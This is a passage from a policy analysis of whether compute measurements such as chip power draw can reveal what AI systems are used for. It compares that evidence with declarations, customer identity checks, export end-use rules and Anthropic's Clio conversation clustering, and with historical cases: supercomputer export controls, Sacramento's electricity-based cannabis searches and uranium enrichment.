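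*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how declarations could support a limit on large training runs. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, inspectors would confirm as many entries as they could, and the operator would then show that the unconfirmed chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors could confirm some entries by repeating the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted.

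Suppose 10,000 H100 chips run for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 7 million of them. At the speed Meta reached in training Llama 3.1 405B, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours would provide about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is far too little for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the inspectors can rule one out at this site without knowing what happened in those hours. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the three researchers who simulated the data-centre meter, similarly uses power readings to derive an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have run, but does not determine what kind it was.

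Scher and Thiergart thought it "likely difficult" to classify work from readings such as power draw if a government was trying to break an agreement. The experiments of 2026 have since made classification look more promising for ordinary work, but they don't settle whether it would succeed against such a government. Scher and Thiergart also thought that temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors would then have recordings whose labels they knew to be correct.

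A cloud company may declare more than readings of the chips' electric current can confirm. If it declares "inference with Llama 3.1 405B for algebra lessons", the readings may well confirm that the chips are running inference. But the readings would probably look just as normal if the same model were writing fraudulent e-mails of the same length.

### Recognising a model or a program

Readings can sometimes identify the kind of model as well as the workload class. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected readings from 3,430 training jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. The jobs used 26 designs of neural network, the type of program that underlies modern AI, for images, language and graphs (networks of connected points, such as atoms in a molecule). The best classifier identified the design correctly 93% of the time from 60 seconds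 of seven kinds of reading. Its accuracy was only 82% in the first minute of a job, perhaps because the computer was still loading data, which looks similar for every design.

A model's design may suggest what sort of data it handles, but often not what the model is used for. U-Net, for example, is a design that divides an image into regions. A hospital can train it to outline tumours, and a mapping company can train it to outline roads.

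The design also doesn't establish what a model can do. If the school and the fraudster each train a copy of Llama 3.1 405B further on their own material, the copies will have different skills but still perform the same operations on the same number of parameters, so their power draw should be nearly the same. Telemetry can rule out some models by size. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so a machine with 10 gigabytes of memory in use can't be holding all of it.

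Supercomputer centres have tried to recognise individual programs, partly to check that scientists run the work they applied to do. In 2014, for example, researchers used a US National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by performing repetitive calculations.

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the electric current of a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran test programs that imitate common scientific ones. They used a classifier to identify each program from the current, and scored it from 0 to 1 by combining how many of a program's runs it found with how often it was right when it named that program. Six of the ten programs scored above 0.85, and three of those scored a perfect 1. The classifier did badly on others, including a program that sorts whole numbers. It found every run of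 that program but was right only 17% of the time when it named it, because it mistook most of the other programs for it.

Familiar programs can be identified from much less data. In *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021) used a method inspired by the song-recognition app Shazam. They averaged one memory reading over the second minute of a run, rounded the result and looked it up in a dictionary of earlier runs. With 11 known programs, this scored above 0.95 on the same scale. The method did worse on programs and input sizes that were not in the dictionary. Input size mattered because it changed the readings of some programs. One program gave a reading of 6,000 at every input size, but another's readings ranged from 7,800 to 11,000.

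*Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) reviews several methods that classify programs from monitoring readings, but it compares the program files instead. Both kinds of classifier can identify only programs that someone has already given them. Copos and Peisert think this is acceptable on supercomputers, where 10 to 50 programs often account for 60 to 80% of the work.

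Recognising a program can reveal the subject of the work if the program does only one job. A program that simulates earthquakes, for example, is good evidence that somebody is studying earthquakes. Recognising a program is weaker evidence of the work's purpose, since a laboratory could use the same program for simulating molecules to develop a medicine or a poison.

Nvidia put program recognition to commercial use in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that the company wanted to sell to gamers, so it released the RTX 3060 with a built-in limiter. The limiter detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved their speed, while games still ran at full speed.

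The mining limiter came close to identifying a use, because people have hardly any reason to perform mining calculations except to earn coins. But it detected only that a card was mining, not why, so it would slow down a student mining to pay the rent just as much as a thief mining on a stolen graphics card. It also relied on a clear difference between mining and drawing a game, whereas two uses of the same language model differ much less.

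### When customers share a model

The cloud company's three customers may even use the same chip at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues describe how software that serves language models commonly processes several requests together and changes which requests are in the group at every step. A single power reading would then cover an algebra lesson, a credit assessment and a fraudulent e-mail.

If each customer had separate chips, readings over several weeks might give some evidence of what each customer used them for. The school's chips would probably be quiet at night and during the holidays, and the bank's would not follow the school calendar. But the readings would be least useful for telling the fraudster from the bank's service desk, which is the distinction an inspector most needs to make. Both write to the same people, probably at similar times of day, so their patterns could be much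 alike.

Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their readings contain no training data, parameters or application code. Customers have good reason to want that protection, and a rule that only concerns training may not need more information. But because the readings contain nothing about the text a model produces, they can't show whether it is writing the school's lessons or the fraudster's letters.

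Some physical measurements of a running chip can reveal content, including what a customer is writing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the design and parameters of neural networks from physical traces, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from the activity of a mixture-of-experts model. Because the text determines which parts of such a model are active, a record of the active parts contains information about the text.

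An inspector who used such a measurement would in effect be reading customers' messages, which raises the same privacy objections as reading them directly. The messages also might not show their purpose, because the fraudster imitates the bank's e-mails.

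## What kinds of information do show how an AI system is used?

An inspector can learn what people use an AI system for by asking its maker, finding out who the customers are, or looking at what customers ask it to do. All of these can reveal a subject or a purpose, which a count of operations can't. The most informative ones also intrude the most on customers' privacy.

### What the maker or customer declares

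The EU's high-risk rules rely on the provider's own statement of a system's intended purpose. A company that sells software "for assessing loan applicants" has declared its use, and the statement reveals almost nothing about customers because it describes only the product. It is also fairly good evidence of how the system is used, since few banks would buy a credit system described as something else. But it doesn't cover uses that differ from the stated purpose.

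The developer of a general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare. Meta can say that Llama 3.1 405B writes, translates and programs, but that only describes its capabilities. A company that builds a tutor or a credit system on the model can declare what its product is for. When someone types requests directly into a chatbot, there is no such company, and only the user knows the purpose.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies renting out enough chips to train a leading model also ask each customer to declare what the chips are for. The cloud company would then classify the work automatically and investigate if the result didn't match the declaration. For example, it could check a customer's claim to be training several small models instead of one large one.

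This check, like others that compare chip readings with a declaration, covers only the workload class and the amount of computation. To confirm that the work involves a subject such as drug discovery, the cloud company would have to inspect the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues say providers typically can't do this, by design.

Confidential computing might eventually help. The customer's program would run in a protected part of the chip, which could prove selected facts about the program, such as the type of training data, without revealing the rest. This could confirm that a model was trained on protein sequences, but not what its developer wanted it for.

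### Who the customer is

Banks have to verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". Heim and colleagues recommend similar checks for anyone who rents enough computing to train a leading model. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information, including names, identity documents, bank details and internet addresses. For risky customers, they could commission reports on who ultimately owns a company, as the finance industry does. Few customers need this much computing, so each check could be thorough.

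A customer's identity can be strong evidence of how they use an AI system. Suppose that everyone who wants to send e-mails in a bank's name must prove that they work for the bank, and that 99% of honest senders and 5% of fraudsters pass. Failing the check would then multiply the odds of fraud by 95. If one sender in 1,000 is a fraudster, about 9% of those who fail would be fraudsters. That is too few to justify refusing everyone who fails, but the result of the check is still far better evidence than the chip's power draw, which would be much the same for honest senders and fraudsters.

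The 5% who pass are a problem because customers can fake much of the information that cloud companies collect. A legitimate customer can also have a dishonest employee. And the checks would cover only direct customers. Heim and colleagues exclude services that provide ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, so their scheme would not cover a fraudster who sends requests to a cloud company's copy of Llama.

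In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Such checks collect personal and financial details from honest and dishonest customers alike, but do not involve reading their code or messages.

### Export rules that depend on the end use

An end-use control is a rule that depends on what someone will do with an item, not on its technical specification. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that enforces export rules, explained how such controls apply to AI in May 2025. According to BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), companies may need a licence for certain activities if they have "knowledge" that an AI model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The activities include:

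- exporting advanced chips to a foreign cloud company that will train models for parties with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries
- transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will train such models
- providing services that help with the training, if the provider is a "U.S. person"

The statement gives no amount of training compute. A small model for a nerve-gas programme could require a licence under these controls, even though a very large one for translating novels would not. This rule comes closer to regulating purpose directly than any other rule on AI and computing described so far.

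It can do so only because the exporter has to know something about the purpose. The guidance lists warning signs, and BIS adds that exporters may not "self-blind", or avoid finding out. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* mentions customers who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, who are evasive about their parent company, or who have no apparent legitimate need for so many chips. The purchase history is weak evidence on its own, since a start-up founded in 2023 couldn't have bought anything before then. A lack of legitimate need is stronger evidence, but the exporter has to understand the customer's business to judge it.

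One of the warning signs is the size of a data centre. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's alert, describes advice that exporters look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figure. Exporters can use size to choose which data centres to investigate, but the investigation has to establish whom each data centre serves and why.

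The licence duty comes from the Export Administration Regulations. The guidance is not itself a regulation, and the duty would remain if BIS withdrew the guidance. But WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that the guidance can give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers the duty. An exporter who has read the warning signs will find it harder to claim ignorance.

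### How Anthropic groups conversations without reading them

A company that runs a model on its own servers has the most direct evidence of use, which is the text of the requests. But millions of messages arrive every day, too many for people to read, and users share medical worries and business plans in them. In 2024 Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations with its Claude models without staff reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

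1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
2. Software turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A procedure called k-means sorts the lists into groups. It picks a number of centre points, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
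4. The software discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
5. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details. Another check by a model removes any group whose summary still contains some.
6. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow, so that staff can start at "writing assistance" and work down to something like dark comedy.

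*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of summary, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group too small to keep. It also describes the final check, which grades each summary from 1 (contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details).

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group that reached the analysts contained private information. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and artificial conversations may be tidier than real ones. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

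Clio can identify what a general-purpose model is being applied to, which none of the chip readings did. If the school's pupils used Claude, their lessons would probably end up in a group about algebra. Purpose is harder to identify. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't definitively determine what a user intends, particularly if the user misrepresents it, and that it has no information about what happens after the conversation. The bank's e-mails and the fraudster's could well end up in the same group. Clio also misses single cases of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

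### What the usage studies found

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish statistics on what people ask Claude and ChatGPT for. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations by what Claude produced. The previous report, *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), covers a week in February, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) summarises its figures. Another Anthropic study, published on 5 November, covers only research use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) gives the shares.

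| Study | Sample | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, February 2026 | 1 million conversations, from the Claude.ai website and from software that connects to Claude | Coding 35% |
| Claude, June 2026 report | Continuous sample of chats and of Cowork, a product for longer tasks | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
| Claude in research, November 2026 | 207,049 sessions | Data analysis 33.7% |
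| ChatGPT, September 2026 | 1 million messages from adults on individual plans | Practical guidance 28.1%, writing 21.4%, seeking information 20.2% |

The shares are not comparable across rows, because the studies count different things. Even the same classifier can give different shares when messages are sampled differently. In an earlier paper, OpenAI and Harvard researchers put information seeking at 24% of ChatGPT use in mid-2025, while OpenAI's newer series gives 18.3% for June of that year. The researchers took one message from each conversation they sampled, whereas OpenAI samples all messages equally for the newer series, so long conversations count for more. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says that this difference changes some of the shares. It would explain at least part of the gap if people tend to look things up in short conversations.

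Unlike Clio's method, OpenAI's uses a model to assign each message a label from a fixed list. Software first removes personal details, and the model receives up to ten earlier messages for context. OpenAI also adds a little random noise to the published totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can reliably work out from them what any one person wrote. The labels lose some detail. Tutoring counts as "practical guidance" along with other how-to advice, and "writing" would presumably cover both the bank's e-mails and the fraudster's.

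Anthropic states that what Claude produces doesn't show what the output is for. Of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy, 44% were for work and 49% were personal. Translations were split even more evenly, with 42% for work and 44% personal.

The same report counts the tokens in work conversations, which allows a direct comparison of computation with use. Conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. A very long conversation is therefore evidence that the user is building an app rather than asking for an explanation. But the token count doesn't show whether the app is for a bank or imitates one.

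Token counts are less informative about occupations. Conversations about tasks from better-paid jobs tend to be longer. But those about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Token counts also don't reflect which model answered, and a larger model performs more operations per token.

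Usage statistics are a poor way to find crime. The methodology OpenAI published for an earlier release of the data excludes deleted conversations, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, and banned accounts. If OpenAI caught a fraudster and closed his account, his messages would drop out of the sample.

### Finding out what one customer is doing

To catch misuse, Anthropic runs Clio without some of its privacy protections. This version keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final check for private details, and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may view these results. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which this revealed what people were doing.

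In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, found that someone was coordinating them, and banned them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play.

The third case began with heavy traffic from several accounts, which is close to a measurement of compute. A busy law firm could also produce heavy traffic, so staff had to investigate to learn that the account holders were reselling access to Claude.

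These cases are better evidence of users' purposes, or something close to them, than any statistic, because staff could compare accounts and read the conversations Clio had flagged. But they can't show how common misuse is, because a company can report only the misuse it has caught.

Automatic judgments are less reliable, even with the full text. Anthropic found that its safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations, wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, questions about computer security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also missed some conversations, flagging only 31% of a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Partly for this reason, Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

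Some purposes become clear only over several conversations. A hacker might ask about a weakness in a company's software on Monday and, in a separate conversation on Thursday, ask for code to exploit it. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, requests from sensitive business customers are usually checked in isolation and deleted at once, which would miss the connection between the two requests. Anthropic now keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days.

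OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a proposed alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer receives the full alert about suspicious activity, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. That could work well for a bank that wants to know whether an employee is misusing the model. It seems much less useful if the customer is the criminal, because he could decline to share the details.

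### Models that leave no records with anyone else

A company can examine conversations only if they pass through its servers. But anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and many smaller models and run them without telling the developer. Sastry and colleagues give this as a reason to govern chips, since trained models, unlike hardware, are easy to copy. The table shows who outside the fraudster's business would normally have each kind of information about him.

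| Information | Chatbot on the developer's servers | Downloaded model on rented chips | Downloaded model on his own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he says it is for | The developer, if it asks | The cloud company, if it asks | Nobody |
| Who he is | The developer, from his account | The cloud company, from his account | Perhaps whoever sold him the machine |
| What he asks the model | The developer, unless it deletes the text | Nobody | Nobody |
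| How much computation he performs | The developer | The cloud company, at least roughly | Nobody, unless someone monitors the machine |

OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War suggests that a developer's ability to check how its model is used depends heavily on who runs the model. In a reposted copy of its statement on the contract, OpenAI (2026) says that it is not deploying its models on edge devices, meaning hardware outside a data centre, where they might be used in autonomous weapons. It also says that its deployment method lets it verify, with classifiers among other things, that the department keeps to the agreed limits. Neither Meta nor any other outside party can make such a check on a copy of Llama that someone runs on their own hardware.

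Chip monitoring would fill in only the last row of the table, but it may be worth doing when an operator has thousands of chips. If the readings showed that a large private cluster with no known customers was running inference all day, an inspector would have a reason to ask the owner what it was for, and perhaps to seek a warrant for the records on the machines.

They would probably not even do that for the e-mail fraud. A 3-billion-parameter model can write 100,000 e-mails in about half an hour on a single A100, as calculated earlier, and Sastry and colleagues would exclude such small-scale computing from governance, partly to protect privacy. If a government monitored every such chip, it would also collect readings from gamers, students and small businesses, and the fraudster's half-hour of computing would look like theirs. The police are more likely to learn of the fraud from the bank's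 customers, who have the e-mails and know they have lost money.

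## What happened when other resources were measured to infer their use?

Governments have tried to infer use from measurements before. American officials controlled supercomputer exports based on speed, police in Sacramento looked for cannabis growers among households that used a lot of electricity, and nuclear inspectors measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Of these measurements, only uranium enrichment is good evidence of use by itself, because highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses. Officials had to find out more about the computer buyers and the households, because fast computers and high electricity use have many innocent explanations.

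### How MTOPS measured a supercomputer

From the early 1990s, the United States used a computer's rating in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, to decide whether it needed an export licence. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which reviews government programmes for Congress, the rating indicates a computer's raw speed, not how well it performs on a given application.

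MTOPS is a rate, like FLOP/s. The official formula took the number of operations a processor could perform per second and multiplied it by

1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

where the word length is the number of bits in each number the processor handles. The result is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit ones. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. A computer with 16 processors of 500 MTOPS each was therefore rated at 500 + (15 × 0.75 × 500), or 6,125 MTOPS.

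The formula does not include the program or the user. It would rate a single A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, at about 156 million MTOPS.

### Looking for a threshold between two limits

The Clinton administration relaxed the controls in 1996 on the basis of a Stanford University study. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, had asked whether any threshold could still work. Two of the authors later repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer. As their follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, explains, the controls rested on three premises:

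- Some important military problems are impossible to solve properly without very fast computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientists and the armed forces to pursue such applications.
- Very fast computers have features that make it possible to control them.

The first premise sets an upper limit for the threshold. If a weapons calculation needs at least 10,000 MTOPS and the threshold is 15,000, a buyer can get a suitable computer without a licence. The third premise sets a lower limit, because requiring licences for computers that are already on sale everywhere achieves little. A threshold can work only if important military applications need more computing power than is available from computers whose sale nobody can control.

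According to GAO's (1998) summary of the Stanford findings, national security programmes used computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. The researchers thought that controls below 7,000 would cost too much, become increasingly ineffective and burden the computer industry unreasonably. A threshold of 7,000 would therefore have covered both groups of applications and been just high enough to enforce. If uncontrollable computers became slightly faster, the government would have to give up on the applications at 7,000 and try to protect those that needed 10,000.

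Such a threshold, like the minimum compute for a use, can rule out the most demanding military work but can't show that a particular buyer plans to do that work.

The 1996 rules therefore considered the buyer. GAO reports that one aim was to fit the control levels and licence conditions to the risk at each destination. Exporters to a group of countries that included India, Pakistan, Russia and China needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or connected with weapons of mass destruction, and above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian. An exporter had to know something about how a computer would be used before it could apply the correct threshold.

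### What the reviewers objected to

A 1998 GAO review, also called *Export Controls*, concluded that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its claim that these computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. GAO's companion report found that the government had relaxed the controls before identifying those military uses itself. The Department of Energy finished a study of nuclear weapons uses in June 1998, more than two years after the change, and the Defense Department's study was still incomplete that September.

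The dispute over controllability was partly about what foreign companies were selling. GAO told Congress that countries in the restricted group could not buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Russia, China and India had built fast computers, but GAO understood that their capabilities were limited. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that nobody could control machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS in 1998. It is weaker evidence about later years, because buyers could link small computers together. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

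The government repeatedly increased its thresholds. In 1993 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. In August 2000, according to a later GAO review, President Clinton announced a licence threshold of 28,000 MTOPS for countries like Russia and China, about 144 times the supercomputer definition in force before the 1993 change. Ordinary computers had become faster, so a threshold that once covered machines in a few laboratories would have covered those in many offices.

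Nobody can calculate from these reviews how often the controls were wrong about a buyer. When officials refused a licence, they seldom had a way to learn what the buyer would have done with the computer, and when they granted one, they had to visit the computer to check. Congress required checks on all high-performance computers exported to the restricted countries after November 1997, but the Commerce Department did not visit those sent to China before the two governments reached an arrangement in June 1998, because it thought trying would be futile. A visit can confirm that a computer is still in the weather office, but the inspector would have to examine its programs to learn whether it had been used to forecast the weather.

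### The Cray that India bought for the monsoon

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, on which its farmers depend. In December 1986, the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described the machine as able to predict weather or design nuclear weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. After a year of deadlock, India and the United States had just reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for the $15 million computer.

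They signed the final agreements in October 1987. An Indian spokesman said the computer was for monsoon and other agricultural research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

The United States also limited the computer's power. It agreed to sell a Cray X-MP/14, which had one processor, but not an X-MP/24, which had two. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models contained the same technology and identical processors. Both models could forecast rain. If a weapons calculation could also run on either, it would take roughly twice as long on the smaller model, so the limit would slow any misuse without preventing it.

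American officials therefore set conditions on the computer's use. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer stayed under direct American security at a forecasting centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that the United States had blocked its use for space and nuclear research. India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research group built their own supercomputers instead.

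The conditions seem to have stopped at least one use. According to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), an account on a website about Cray's history, Cray officials pointed to a *Times of India* report that Indian scientists had been refused permission to run "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft. The request is unlikely to have been a great surprise, because the Prime Minister of India (1987) had named the supercomputer and the Light Combat Aircraft as the two projects with special symbolic status in the countries' technical cooperation, in a letter to President Reagan in October 1987.

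This episode is some evidence that on-site controls worked, although the account comes from the company that wanted to sell the computers. The controls depended on knowing who the scientists were and what they wanted to calculate. If they had been let in, a meter recording the Cray's speed or running hours would have shown nothing unusual.

The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the arms control agency at first opposed selling a Cray supercomputer to Israeli universities, while the Commerce and State Departments supported the sale. The Department of Energy then voted for the Cray but against some smaller machines, reasoning that scientists working on a bomb would be less likely to get caught if they used a small computer of their own.

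Cray similarly argued that anyone with military secrets would avoid a computer on an open network. An official who opposed the sale thought safeguards were impossible because too many people could use the machine. They disagreed about whether sharing a computer would deter misuse or hide it. But if the Department of Energy was right, the less powerful computers were more dangerous, and a threshold based on speed would have ranked them in the wrong order.

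### Sacramento's lists of high electricity users

Cannabis grown indoors needs strong lamps, which use a lot of electricity. Around 2014, a police captain in Sacramento, California, arranged for the city's police to get lists of customers who used a lot of power from the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity company. The city wanted to find illegal growers before their houses caught fire or attracted robbers.

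The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to Reason, which quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued over the lists. The City of Sacramento explains in its answer to the lawsuit, *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), that growers had turned to more efficient equipment to avoid detection. But the lower threshold also caught more people with air conditioning, electric cars or large houses. An average American household uses about 900 kWh a month, so many ordinary families could reach 2,800 with just a hot summer and a few large appliances.

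Some officials were also unclear about what they were measuring. Records in EFF's *Stipulation re Voluminous Evidence* (2025) include an October 2015 request from the county sheriff's office for homes with "power wattage use over 5,000 watts". Two days later, the city police asked for homes above 5,000 kWh. Watts measure a rate and kWh a total, and people confuse FLOP/s with FLOP in the same way. A home that drew 5,000 watts continuously for 30 days would use 3,600 kWh, which is below the police threshold.

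### From 10,000 customers to four

Total electricity use was such weak evidence of cannabis growing that the city added a second test. Growers usually give young cannabis plants 18 hours of light a day and mature ones 12. In the procedure the city describes, SMUD first listed the customers in each zip code who used more than 2,800 kWh. A civilian police employee removed addresses outside the city, and SMUD then checked whether the remaining customers' electricity use followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle.

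In July 2023, SMUD sent the police data on more than 10,000 customers, according to EFF's brief, as quoted by smartmeterscience in *Electronic Frontier Foundation*. About 4,800 were left after the city removed addresses outside its limits. By October, SMUD had found the pattern at only four of the remaining addresses, or about one in 1,200.

If those four were the only growers, a list based on the monthly total alone would have been wrong about 4,796 of the 4,800 homes. The real number of growers is unknown. A grower who lit two rooms at different times might not show the pattern, and someone with a heater on a timer might. Still, the pattern distinguished between homes that looked the same by their totals. The power readings that distinguish training from inference are better than a compute total for the same reason.

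The police's final lists in 2024 were similarly short, with nine homes in March, six in August and nine in December. Customers who used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh generally got a warning letter. If a customer used more than 8,000 kWh, officers investigated the property and asked a judge for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

The city credits the method with a 97% success rate, but its brief uses that figure in two senses. In one passage, nearly 97% of all investigations into illegal growing started with SMUD's data. In another, 97% of 575 search warrants that began with the data between 2018 and 2023 led police to an illegal grow. The first figure measures how much the police relied on SMUD, and it could be high even if most homes on SMUD's lists had no illegal grow. The second measures accuracy, and it would mean that about 17 searches found no illegal grow.

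Even the 97% figure doesn't give the error rate for electricity readings. Officers got a warrant only after investigating further, so the figure reflects their work as well as SMUD's data. It also leaves out everyone who received a letter or a visit but was never searched under a warrant. EFF counts more than 33,000 tips from SMUD to police over about a decade, far more than the 575 warrants, though the periods differ and some of the tips went to other agencies.

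### The people on the lists

Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor, was one of the people wrongly suspected. In his account, in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, two sheriff's deputies told him that SMUD had reported his home for using too much electricity. They accused him of growing cannabis, which he says nobody there has ever done. One deputy called him a liar and threatened to arrest him. On an earlier visit, a deputy had pushed his wheelchair aside to search the house without a warrant. SMUD later admitted giving the deputies his data.

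Choices made after the measurement also affected who came under suspicion. EFF alleges that a SMUD analyst avoided searching a mainly white neighbourhood, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list before passing it on. EFF adds that more than 85% of the city's fines for growing went to property owners of Asian descent. In its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), SMUD denies editing lists to leave only Asian-sounding names, and points out that electricity readings don't reveal anyone's race. However, the lists also contained names and addresses.

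### What the court decided

California law requires SMUD to keep customers' electricity data confidential, with some exceptions. One allows it to share data with police for an "ongoing investigation". The city argued that its routine requests qualified because they were part of a continuous investigation of illegal growing throughout Sacramento.

Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled against SMUD on 20 November 2025 and entered judgment on 8 January 2026. In the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), she found that SMUD had broken its duty of confidentiality by answering regular police requests for lists covering whole zip codes, made on a SMUD form preprinted with the words "ongoing investigation". She ordered SMUD to stop giving police such lists unless there is an ongoing investigation.

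The ruling, which EFF announced as the end of a dragnet, was a partial victory. The judge rejected the claim that the lists violated the state constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, and all the claims against the city and its police chief. She granted relief to Nguyen and another resident, Khurshid Khoja, but not to the Asian American Liberation Network, which she found had no standing to sue. In March 2026 the two men asked the court for their legal fees in EFF's *Petitioners Khoja and Nguyen's Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorney's Fees* (2026).

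The judgment is about confidentiality and does not assess how well electricity use predicts cannabis growing. Police can no longer request data on everyone in a zip code every few months to look for suspects, but they can still use electricity data to check a suspicion they already have, which is when weak evidence is most useful.

### Why the grade of uranium is different

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two kinds of atom. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The higher the share, the fewer uses remain:

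| Share of uranium-235 | Usual name | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.7% | Natural uranium | Fuel for some reactors; raw material for enrichment |
| 3–5% | Low-enriched uranium | Fuel for most nuclear power stations |
| 5% to just under 20% | High-assay low-enriched uranium | Research reactors and some new reactor designs |
| 20% or more | Highly enriched uranium | Some research reactors, production of medical isotopes, naval reactors, weapons |
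| About 90% or more | Weapons-grade uranium | Weapons and some naval and research reactors |

A uranium sample enriched to 4% is what one would expect from a country with ordinary nuclear power stations. A sample at 90% is much more likely to come from a weapons programme than a civilian one, because no commercial power station needs it. Since 1978, the United States has also helped other countries convert research reactors to low-enriched fuel. Each conversion removes an innocent reason to have the higher grades, so finding them becomes stronger evidence of a weapons programme.

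Uranium's enrichment level, which measures its composition, is far more informative about its purpose than the amount is. A bomb needs only some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while a large power station needs roughly 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, so an official who knew only the weight would find the power station more alarming.

### Why inspectors still count the uranium

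The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, pays close attention to amounts of nuclear material. It defines a "significant quantity" as the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

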